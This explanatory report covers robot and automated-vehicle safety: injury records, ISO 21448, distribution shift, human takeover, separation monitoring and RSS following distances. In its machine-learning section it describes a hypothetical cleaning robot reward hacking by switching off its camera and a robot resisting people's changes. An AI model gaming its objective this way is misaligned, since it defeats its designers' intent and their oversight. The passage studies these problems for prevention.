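OSHA also collects employers' reports of severe injuries, such as amputations and injuries requiring a hospital stay. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet. The injuries probably differ because mobile robots usually hit people low down, while a fixed robot's arm can catch a hand or swing at head height.

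Less serious injuries appear in insurance records. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examines claims to the state's public insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. A keyword search found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each one and accepted fewer than half (1,076) as robot-related, so counts based on keyword searches alone may be too high.

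Most of these injuries were minor. In 85% of the claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work, and cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Six workers who were left permanently unable to work accounted for about half of the total cost of $8.3 million.

The "robot-related" claims also include injuries in which no robot hit the worker. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the claims, overexertion (such as back strain from loading parts) caused 21%, and falls, slips and trips caused 11%. In almost a fifth of the claims, the robot had no power at the time.

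The study's reviewers classed 76% of the claims as involving collaborative robots, but they used that label for work such as assembly, welding and material handling, which ordinary industrial robots also do. The figure therefore doesn't show that the newer, fenceless arms cause most injuries. In 55% of the cases, the reviewers couldn't tell from the description whether the robot was in a cage.

Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% from 2001 to 2020. Suresh and colleagues think that new safety standards may have helped. The timing fits, but the evidence is weak because they had no reliable employee numbers and so could not calculate claim rates. Many very large employers insure themselves and don't appear in the data. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for weeks.

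The federal list of severe injuries evidently leaves out many robot injuries that keep people off work for a week or more. Employers' reports yielded about 10 robot accidents a year across the country, while Ohio's insurer alone handled about eight robot-related claims a year in which a worker missed at least eight days. The two counts use different thresholds, so they can't be compared directly.

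Accident rates per robot are hard to find. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish rate of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. That rate reflects the machines and safeguards of half a century ago, though it would be alarming today, with 5 million industrial robots in factories. They also mention an American car company that had only 16 non-fatal robot accidents in about 24 years. Without knowing how many robots the company had and its rules for recording accidents, we can't tell whether it was unusually safe or just kept incomplete records.

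Injury records could be improved without much new research. Schoonover and colleagues, who include NIOSH staff, point out that robot injuries have no standard code and that injury databases don't explain in detail how each accident happened. Layne reported in 2023 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate robot codes, which would largely remove the need for keyword searches. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports also include the robot's model number. Investigators could then check whether one design repeatedly injures people, which they can't do with any of these datasets.

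### Do robots reduce injuries overall?

A robot can injure some workers and still make a factory safer if it takes over work that would have injured more of them. Sanderson and colleagues noted in 1986 that people often made this argument but that the literature contained no data on the size of the benefit.

A 2022 study by Gihleb, Giuntella, Stella and Wang, summarised by Suresh and colleagues, found that exposure to robots in Germany reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. This supports the idea that robots take over some of the work that wears people out. But disability is not the same as accidental injury, and robots could reduce strain while causing a few more accidents, such as crushed hands.

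The gains may also take time. Suresh and colleagues cite research in developing countries, where injury rates rose in the first years after industries introduced robots, then fell as safety regulation took effect. A country or company new to robots can't assume it will get the German result immediately. Suresh and colleagues also mention a review of 63 case studies in which small manufacturing firms used robots and automation as safety measures. Such case studies can show how a robot removes a hazard, but firms that bought machines to solve a safety problem are not typical of all buyers.

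Robots in well-regulated industries plausibly prevent more harm than they cause, because heavy and repetitive work injures so many people and so few robot deaths are known. That does not show that any particular robot is safe enough. The workers a robot spares from back strain are often different people from the mechanics who have to reach into its cell, so average risk can fall while the mechanics' risk rises.

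### Humanoid robots and viral videos

Hardly any of these statistics can apply to humanoid robots. Layne's data end in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the severe-injury reports in 2022, before companies sold full-size humanoids in any number. Public discussion relies instead on individual incidents and videos. Examples from 2025 and 2026 include a robot striking or kicking a child at a show in China, a robot kicking an engineer during a test, and an incident with a shop robot in Saratov, Russia. The lawsuit against Figure also alleges a near miss.

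A video can show that a robot touched someone, but usually not whether that person was injured. It also may not show whether the robot was acting on its own software or a person was controlling it remotely, and the lesson depends on which it was. Schoonover and colleagues describe an operator in Washington State who bumped his remote control against a demolition robot, which then moved and crushed him against a wall. The lesson of that accident is about the design of remote controls, not a robot's judgment. None of the three humanoid incidents belongs in an injury count until a hospital, an investigator or the robot's operator has answered these questions.

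To calculate an injury rate, researchers would need to know about every injury and how long the robots had operated near people. Video clips don't provide this, even when the incidents are confirmed, because people share the startling ones. A finger caught in a robot's elbow joint with no camera running would attract no attention.

With so few humanoid robots in use, a record free of injuries would also prove little. Suppose all 7,000 or so full-size humanoids sold in 2025 worked among people for a year and nobody was hurt. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as three injuries per 7,000 robots a year, or about one for every 2,300. At that rate, a million robots would injure more than 400 people a year. In reality, many of these robots are in laboratories or pilot projects, so their record is even weaker evidence of safety.

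## Why does a machine do harm when nothing in it has broken?

A machine with no broken part can do harm when it meets a situation that its sensors, software or motors can't handle, or one that its designers never considered. The driverless forklift that killed a dock coordinator in Washington State, for example, was working as designed.

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) explains that the older standard assumes a function is safe as long as it works as intended. That assumption is reasonable for an electric window but poor for a car that has to interpret a busy street, because the car can fail to recognise a cyclist even when every component works properly. ISO 21448 therefore covers dangerous behaviour in systems without faults. Its scope includes driver assistance,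 automated driving, foreseeable misuse and remote operation, but not hacking. ISO has already marked it for revision. The standard covers only road vehicles, but most of its reasoning applies to robots too.

ISO 21448 distinguishes gaps in the requirements (insufficiencies of specification) from technical limits (performance insufficiencies). The forklift arguably had both. Its requirements allowed it to restart without confirming that nobody was under the forks, and its sensor had a blind area.

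*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a performance insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour only in particular circumstances, known as triggering conditions, so it can stay harmless for years. If a car fails to detect an object, the triggering conditions include the object itself and anything that helped hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023). This makes such limits harder to find than faults. A mechanic can find a dead radar in the workshop, but a camera system that misses pale trailers against a bright sky will pass the same inspection.

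### Known and unknown dangers

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they know about the situation and whether the car behaves dangerously in it. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| | Engineers know about it | Engineers don't know about it |
|---|---|---|
| The car behaves safely | Following another car on a dry road | Passing a sofa that someone has left on the verge |
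| The car behaves dangerously | Entering a flooded lane, once tests have revealed the problem | Mistaking a person in a yellow raincoat for a road sign, before anyone has noticed |

The engineers then change the design until the known dangers are acceptably rare, and use testing to show that the unknown ones are too. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of each group represents a number of situations, not an amount of risk. Eliminating a hundred rare dangers could reduce the risk less than eliminating one common one. The standard doesn't set how many dangerous situations may remain. It suggests 16 methods for estimating the remaining risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), and leaves the choice to the developer.

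Testing reduces known dangers much faster than unknown ones. Once engineers know about a danger, they can recreate it on a test track, change the software and repeat the test until the car handles it. If nobody has thought of a situation, they have to wait for it to turn up. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a campaign of 10 billion simulated miles that draws on 100 million miles of recorded driving. This campaign would still miss a substantial fraction of the events that happen once in 100 million miles.

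Rare dangers can cause frequent errors if there are enough different kinds. Suppose a car mishandles 1,000 kinds of situation, and each comes up once in 100 million miles on average. Together they cause a dangerous error every 100,000 miles. In 100 million miles of testing, each kind has a chance of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of never appearing. If engineers perfectly fix every kind they see, about 370 remain, and together these cause a dangerous error about every 270,000 miles.

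Now suppose the same overall error rate comes from 100,000 kinds of situation, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. The same test would reveal about 1% of them, so even fixing those perfectly would leave the error rate almost unchanged.

Statisticians call this a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each kind of event is very rare but there are so many kinds that together they matter. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a self-driving car safe enough. Nobody knows exactly how heavy the tail is for real roads. Some rare situations are easy, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that software may handle a case correctly even though it never came up in development.

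Attempts to correct unsafe behavior may also fail. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while its lights were still flashing, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 news report that a school district had tried to help train the cars to stop for buses, without success. Koopman speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. Engineers can't easily tell which training examples would correct unsafe behavior in such a network.

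### From sensing to action

To respond to something in its path, a self-driving car or mobile robot has to detect the object, classify it, predict what it will do, plan a response and act. An error at any one of these steps can cause an accident.

A machine can fail to detect an obstacle even when its sensor data are good. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models in a simulator, and one of them, TransFuser++, missed obstacles that stood out clearly in its lidar data.

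Classification errors often come from gaps in the training data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble recognising people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently not trained it on scenes with rain or construction zones, where people wear yellow, so the system could treat anything yellow as a road sign.

A machine makes a prediction error when it recognises a road user but misjudges what that road user will do next. In one of the Fail2Drive tests, an emergency vehicle takes the model's right of way. When Fail2Drive replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car, two of the models crashed noticeably more often. These models seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles take their right of way.

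In May 2026 Waymo reported a planning error. On faster roads, its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better sensors would not have helped, because the cars had already detected the water.

Finally, a good plan can fail because the machine can't carry it out. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a steering system with limited capability. If the planned swerve is sharper than the steering can deliver, the car hits the obstacle it was swerving to avoid. Ice can cause the same failure when a plan depends on normal grip.

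Similar accidents can come from errors at different steps in the driving software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes incidents in which Waymo's cars drove into construction zones to the software failing to recognise the zone, giving the wrong priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Engineers need to know which it was, because training the software to recognise more cones won't correct its priorities. The cause is harder to find with end-to-end learning, because the network may have no separate steps to inspect.

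### Accidents in machine learning

Much of how machine-learning researchers now discuss accidents comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper argues that studying accidents in ordinary systems would be more productive than focusing on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, a frequent subject of public debate at the time. It defines an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that results from a badly designed AI system, and it sorts accidents by where the design went wrong.

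A robot in working order can still do harm if its designers give it the wrong objective. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates this with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the designers reward only fast cleaning, the robot may knock over a vase in its way, which is a *negative side effect*. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own camera, which the paper calls *reward hacking*.

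The designers may also know what they want but be unable to check the robot's behaviour often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object on the floor. The paper's term for getting good behaviour from so little feedback is *scalable oversight*.

The last two problems arise in learning. A robot that experiments with ways of mopping should never try a wet mop on an electrical socket, so it needs *safe exploration*. A routine it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, so it also needs *robustness to distributional shift*.

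These problems overlap with those in ISO 21448. A wrong objective is close to an insufficiency of specification, and poor behaviour in an unfamiliar place is close to a performance insufficiency. Reward hacking has no obvious counterpart in the injury records. None of the deaths in the previous section involved a robot exploiting a loophole in its objective, because most of those machines followed fixed programs and had no learned objective. Reward hacking could become more relevant as companies train robots by rewarding them for results.

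### The robot and the vase

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 point per second. The direct route takes 6 seconds and scores 4, but the robot breaks a vase on the way. The route around the vase takes 9 seconds and scores 1. A robot that maximises its score will break the vase, a side effect nobody wanted, even though nothing in the robot is faulty.

The designer can subtract 5 points for breaking the vase. The direct route then scores −1, so the robot goes around. Any penalty above 3 points would work. But the penalty protects only the vase. If somebody leaves a laptop in the same place, the robot will run over it. No designer can list everything a robot might damage in an office.

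An alternative is to penalise every change the robot makes to its surroundings, but this also penalises the changes that useful work requires. Suppose the robot loses a fixed number of points for each object it disturbs. It disturbs the box on every route, and it also disturbs the vase on the direct route. The table compares the scores, including zero for a robot that never starts.

| | No penalty | 5 points for the vase only | 1 point per object | 4 points per object |
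|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 4 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Around the vase | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot still breaks the vase if the penalty is below 2 points per object, and does nothing if it is above 2. No penalty makes it go around the vase, as the designer wants. A larger reward solves the problem here. If the delivery earns 15 points and the penalty is 4 per object, the robot gets 2 points for going around and 1 for taking the direct route. But the designer would have to find such a balance for every task, and a mistake in either direction would make the robot destructive or useless.

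Amodei and colleagues also point out that if the penalty depends on how much the room has changed from its original state, the robot has a reason to resist changes made by other people, such as a colleague rearranging the chairs. Designers can instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be dangerous when a robot is holding a heavy box or a car is on a freeway. The penalty also depends on how the designers describe the room. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if they record the position of its blades, but not if they record only that it is on.

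Another proposal is to penalise the robot's ability to cause changes, so that it wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. A crude version could backfire, because the robot could reduce its penalty by breaking a vase now so that it can't break it later.

Researchers can test such methods in very simple simulated worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes one where a program must push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The program's reward counts only reaching the goal. The researchers separately deduct 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where nobody can get it out. A robot in a real office could cause damage in far more ways. Limits on force and speed are a cruder protection, but they work whether the robot touches a vase or a wrist.

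### Objects that the training data lack

Distribution shift occurs when the situations a machine meets in use differ from those in its training or testing. For example, a driving model may have learned from thousands of examples with cars, cones and pedestrians, but none with a hay bale. If a bale falls from a trailer onto a country road, a human driver can see that something solid is in the way without knowing what it is. The model may have learned to brake only for objects that look like those in its training data, so it may not brake for the bale.

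Recognising an object may not be enough, because the car also has to respond correctly, and objects that look alike may require different actions. *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a set of 3,536 test images with rare objects, therefore groups the objects by what they allow the driver to do. For example, some block the road completely, while others are false alarms that call for no reaction.

The shift can also come from a new combination of familiar things. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training data may contain many people, poles and stop signs but not this combination.

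Gerstenecker and colleagues measured the effect of distribution shift on driving. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair had the same road and traffic, but one contained something new, such as an unfamiliar obstacle, an animal in place of a pedestrian, or trucks or hay bales blocking the whole road. The difference in performance within a pair measures the effect of the new element.

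The seven models' success rate was on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. For example, the model SimLingo succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55% of the altered ones. The altered routes could be completed, since a rule-based driving program that the researchers had adapted to the new situations still succeeded on 95.3% of them. That program had exact information from the simulator, so its result doesn't prove that hand-written rules are better than learning.

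Poor perception explains at most part of the fall. The model PlanT 2.0 also received the exact position of every object, yet its success rate fell from 85% to 58%. It had learned to use the traffic cones beside construction sites as its cue to avoid the sites. When the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign, its score on those routes dropped from 100 to 0. TransFuser++, by contrast, failed when the warning sign was missing.

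The hardest tests required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a complete blockage. In these, four of the better models often kept driving along the lane, as they had learned to do. The models did much better when they only had to slow down for something that looked different. Some of the tests were somewhat artificial, including a wall with a full-size picture of a road on it, and good or bad driving in a simulator may not carry over to real streets. Even so, if a model drives into a plain obstacle in a simulator, its developers have no reason to trust it to avoid one on the road.

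Better training can reduce the problem. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a method that also trains a model on the situations its own driving led to just before an expert had to take over. On the altered Fail2Drive routes, the model's success rate was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. It slowed down and stopped at blocked roads, although its training had not included that exact situation.

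Robots have similar difficulties. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested a control program for household tasks. The program succeeded in 73.8% of attempts under normal conditions, but the rate fell to 55%, then 22.5%, then zero as the researchers increasingly blurred its camera images. Starting the robot from an unfamiliar position reduced success by up to 26 percentage points. These figures measure reliability more than safety, because a robot that fails to pick up a cup has not necessarily endangered anyone.

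*HABIT* (2026) trained a robot on recordings with one person nearby, then had it work near two. The robot completed 65% of its tasks in both cases and avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts over space. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which the training data could not have included. Two collisions are very few, but they show why a task success rate is a poor test of safety, since the rate did not change when a second person was added.

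### Why a human supervisor often fails to help

If a machine can't handle every situation, a person can watch it and step in when needed. This works well when the machine makes frequent mistakes, but less well as it improves, because the supervisor has less to do. A driver who covers 1,000 miles a month in a car that makes one serious error every 10,000 miles will go ten months between errors, on average, and must be paying attention when one happens.

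*Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises several older studies of how people behave when using driving automation. In one, drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than people driving manually, even when the car sounded an alert. Other work found that people looked at the road less and became more tired as the level of automation rose. Drivers supervising a Level 2 system also became complacent. ISO lists inattention at Level 2 as an example of how a person's use of a system can create a hazard, so a carmaker can't treat it simply as the driver's fault. Inattention also contributed to the best-known self-driving death, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when the safety driver of an Uber test car was looking away from the road.

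A driver's inattention can cancel much of the benefit of better software. As an invented example, suppose that a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 90% of them, which leaves one uncaught error every 10,000 miles. The manufacturer then makes the software ten times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and catches only half of the errors. The car now has one uncaught error every 20,000 miles, so safety has only doubled. With different numbers, the improved car could be more dangerous than the old one.

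Even a driver who is willing to take back control from an automated car needs time to do so. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how people do this. In the review, takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The table gives some of the average times from the review and distances calculated from them.

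| Drivers | Average takeover time (s) | Distance covered at 65 mph (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers | 1.14 | 33 |
| 520 takeover cases in published studies | 2.72 | 79 |
| Younger drivers who were reading | 3.61 | 105 |
| Older drivers who were reading | 4.33 | 126 |

The real-car figure is lower, perhaps because the manufacturers' drivers were already watching the road. The averages in the published studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the maximum is an outlier. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found no other value above 8.7 seconds in the same data. Traffic also affects takeover time. In one experiment, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic.

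An average is a poor basis for design because some people take much longer. Among the older drivers who were reading, someone one standard deviation slower than average would need 6.2 seconds and travel about 180 metres in that time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that safety depends on whether the driver has understood the situation as well as on how quickly they respond. Liang and colleagues report that people with little warning tend to respond fast but badly. Warning drivers earlier helps only up to a point, and they may dismiss much earlier warnings as false alarms.

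All of these measurements assume that something prompts the driver, usually a request from the car. A car with a performance insufficiency may not make that request, because the same software that misinterprets the situation would have to detect the error. The driver then has to notice the error before anything like the takeover time begins.

Robotaxi companies use remote assistants instead of a driver in the seat. The assistants can help when a car has stopped at a confusing junction and requests help. Koopman thinks robotaxis need them for now, but he points out that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car may not request help. An assistant may also need tens of seconds to understand the scene, which is far too long if the car is still moving at speed.

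The measures in ISO 21448 include handing control to a person and restricting what the machine may do. A restriction might keep a car off fast roads during heavy rain until its developers have fixed its response to flooding. The operator loses some business, but unlike a handover, the restriction doesn't depend on anybody paying attention.

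## How do engineers keep a moving machine from hurting people?

Engineers first try to remove a hazard, then guard against what they can't remove, and use warnings and training for the risk that remains. The order matters because the earlier measures work even when people aren't paying attention. A light robot arm can't hit hard even if the worker beside it is distracted, but a warning sign works only if the worker reads and obeys it.

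OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for American workplace inspectors, ranks protective measures in the same way and puts helmets and gloves near the bottom. For robots that work close to people, it recommends rounded edges, padding on sharp corners and springs that limit force. It warns that a robot able to lift only 3 kilograms can still be dangerous, depending on its use. Two identical robots in one plant need separate risk assessments, because one may stand next to a walkway and the other next to a wall, where a person who would otherwise be pushed away can be clamped.

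Designers can't remove every hazard, because a robot that lifts car doors has to be strong. Where a hazard remains, they have to keep people away from the moving robot or make it stop before it reaches them.

### Fences, interlocked doors and lockout

A fence lets a robot run at full speed because nobody is within reach. Workers still need a way in, so the fence has a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Light curtains stop the robot when someone breaks a beam across an opening, and pressure mats and laser scanners detect a person on the floor around it. Each device protects only the area it covers. The Michigan die-casting robot that killed a man in 1984 had an interlocked gate, but the rails beside the gate left gaps wide enough to walk through.

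Some jobs, such as teaching the robot a new movement, require a person inside the fence while the robot has power. For these jobs, the robot runs in a manual mode at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the worker holds an enabling device, usually a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops it, because a frightened person may do either. At that speed limit, the robot travels less than 40 centimetres in a second and a half, which gives the worker a fair chance to step back.

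Lockout is the main protection during repairs that don't need power. The worker switches off the energy supply, puts a personal padlock on the switch and attaches a tag with their name. They then release any stored energy, since a compressed spring, a pressurised cylinder or a raised arm can still move after the electricity is off. Finally, they try to start the machine to check that it has no power. If several people work on it, each adds a lock, and the machine can't restart until the last person has removed theirs. In the Goseong palletiser accident, a padlock belonging to the man inside should have prevented his colleague's reset button from restarting the machine.

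The United States has no federal workplace standard specific to robots, according to OSHA's *Robotics*, so inspectors apply general rules on lockout and machine guarding. The lockout rule dates from 1989, and *OSHA in the age of robotics* (Paraventi, 2019) reported that the agency had asked for comments on updating it. An OSHA presentation reports 1,878 citations under the lockout rule and 1,279 under the main machine-guarding rule in fiscal year 2021. These figures aren't limited to robots, but they suggest that many employers neglect a precaution that requires little more than a padlock and some time.

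People probably skip lockout mainly because it takes time. If a robot jams ten times in a shift, a worker who follows the full procedure each time will fall behind. A gripper that jams less often, or a tool for clearing jams from outside the fence, reduces the temptation to skip it.

### How separation monitoring works

In separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before it can reach them. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* defines the protective separation distance as the smallest distance that still lets the robot stop before a collision. ISO/TS 15066 calculates it as a sum:

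S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z

S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for how far a body part can reach into the area before the sensor detects it. Z covers errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

When the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 metres per second, as *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains. Suppose the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. During those 0.4 seconds the person walks 0.64 metres. The robot travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. If C and Z together are 0.2 metres, then

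S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the distance. A faster reaction reduces how far the person moves as well as how far the robot moves, so it helps more than one would expect from the robot's speed alone.

The next table repeats the calculation for two other robot speeds, assuming that the robot brakes equally hard each time.

| Robot speed (m/s) | Person's approach (m) | Robot's travel (m) | C + Z (m) | Separation distance (m) |
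|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.12 |

People can safely come much closer to a robot when it is moving slowly, so many systems adjust the robot's speed by zone. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement in which the robot runs at full speed when the person is far away, slows down when they enter a middle zone and stops when they enter the nearest one. Designers can also combine zones with force limiting, so that by the time the robot could touch someone, it is moving slowly enough for the contact to be acceptable.

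Published separation distances can be too small. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives 0.236 metres for a UR10e, a widely used collaborative arm, moving at 5 metres per second, but this leaves out the reach allowance and the error in the person's position. It also assumes the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and within 5 centimetres. An arm braking evenly from 5 metres per second would travel 25 centimetres in that time, so the required distance would be nearly twice as large even before adding the missing terms.

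Better sensing can make the robot more productive. If the system can detect that the person in the first example is standing still, S_h is zero and the distance falls to 0.45 metres. The system must then detect immediately when the person starts to walk. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people, so that the robot can speed up when everybody is far enough away. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* proposes telling people apart from machines such as delivery vehicles, which need less protection. The danger is that the system could mistake a person for a vehicle and leave them unprotected, whereas the opposite mistake only wastes a few seconds.

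The system also has to determine when the robot may start again. Some robots resume automatically once the sensors no longer detect anyone. This is safe only if the sensors cover every place a person could be, and the sensor on the driverless forklift in Washington State did not.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and following distance

A car needs a gap to the car ahead, just as a robot needs a separation distance, because both take time to react and room to stop. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turned this into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems.

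Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash. It can't ensure that the car is never in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a busy freeway can do nothing to stop a neighbour from swerving into it. The rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. A car must also avoid a crash that somebody else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

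For two cars in the same lane, RSS considers a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes fairly gently. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

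Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car's acceleration is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 7.5 + 0.25 metres before braking, by which time its speed is 16 metres per second, and then needs 16²/8 = 32 metres to stop. The front car stops in 15²/16, or about 14.1 metres, so

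d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres

This is a gap of about 1.7 seconds, slightly less than the two-second rule that many drivers learn.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which starts with a safe gap, and brakes as the rules require whenever the gap becomes too short, will never hit the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the rule for following and braking with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof. The proof applies only if the front car never brakes harder than b_f or rolls backwards, and the rear car can always brake at b_r.

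If the front car in the example hits a fallen boulder and stops instantly, the rear car needs a gap of 39.8 metres instead of 25.7, because the front car no longer travels 14.1 metres while braking. RSS could allow for this by setting b_f extremely high, but then every car would have to treat the one ahead as stationary, and normal traffic would be impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since the choice depends partly on how much delay people will accept for extra safety.

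### What the proof leaves out

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the RSS formula in detail in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of the authors, but the paper is fairly critical. They point out that the formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens before then.

This happens when the rear car has the better brakes. In the example above, suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4. The rear car would stop in a shorter distance, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car is still accelerating for the first half second while the front car slows down. The gap shrinks by 0.75 metres in that time, and by another 1.1 metres while the rear car brakes to the front car's speed. If the gap was less than about 1.9 metres at the start, the cars collide.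 The original proof assumed that the rear car has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula for when it has the stronger ones.

The other problem they raise is harder to fix. The car's own braking ability has to be known, and it depends on the tyres, the temperature of the brakes, the slope and the few square centimetres of road under each wheel. On a snowy road, the front car may brake on a cleared strip while the car behind, slightly to the side, is on ice. They calculated safe gaps for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph). The gap is 48.6 metres if both can brake very hard, but 727 metres if the front car can brake very hard and the rear car is on ice.

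A car that always kept the longer gap would be impractical on a summer day. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operating domain into many small parts, such as "flat, dry freeway" and "hill with possible ice", and proving a safe gap for each. The car must then identify which part it is in. The proofs remain exact, but they don't show that the car has identified the right part. If it mistakes ice for wet asphalt, it will keep too short a gap.

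The formula also assumes that the car has detected the vehicle ahead and measured its distance and speed correctly. To make this likely, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. If each system missed a dangerous object once in about 30,000 hours, and the misses were independent, both would miss the same one about once in a billion hours. Developers could then test each system over a manageable number of hours. But the misses may not be independent, because heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time, and two networks may have learned from the same incomplete data.

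### Safeguards that can fail

All of these safeguards depend on parts that can break. A laser scanner that keeps reporting an empty area when someone is there is worse than no scanner, because people have come to trust it. Functional safety addresses such failures, mostly through redundancy. Two separate channels monitor the same gate or measure the same speed, and the robot stops if their readings differ.

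Suppose each of two channels has a one in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in a million. But if 5% of failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as water in a shared cabinet or the same programming error, the chance is about one in 20,000. Engineers therefore often use channels of different designs and run the cables along different routes.

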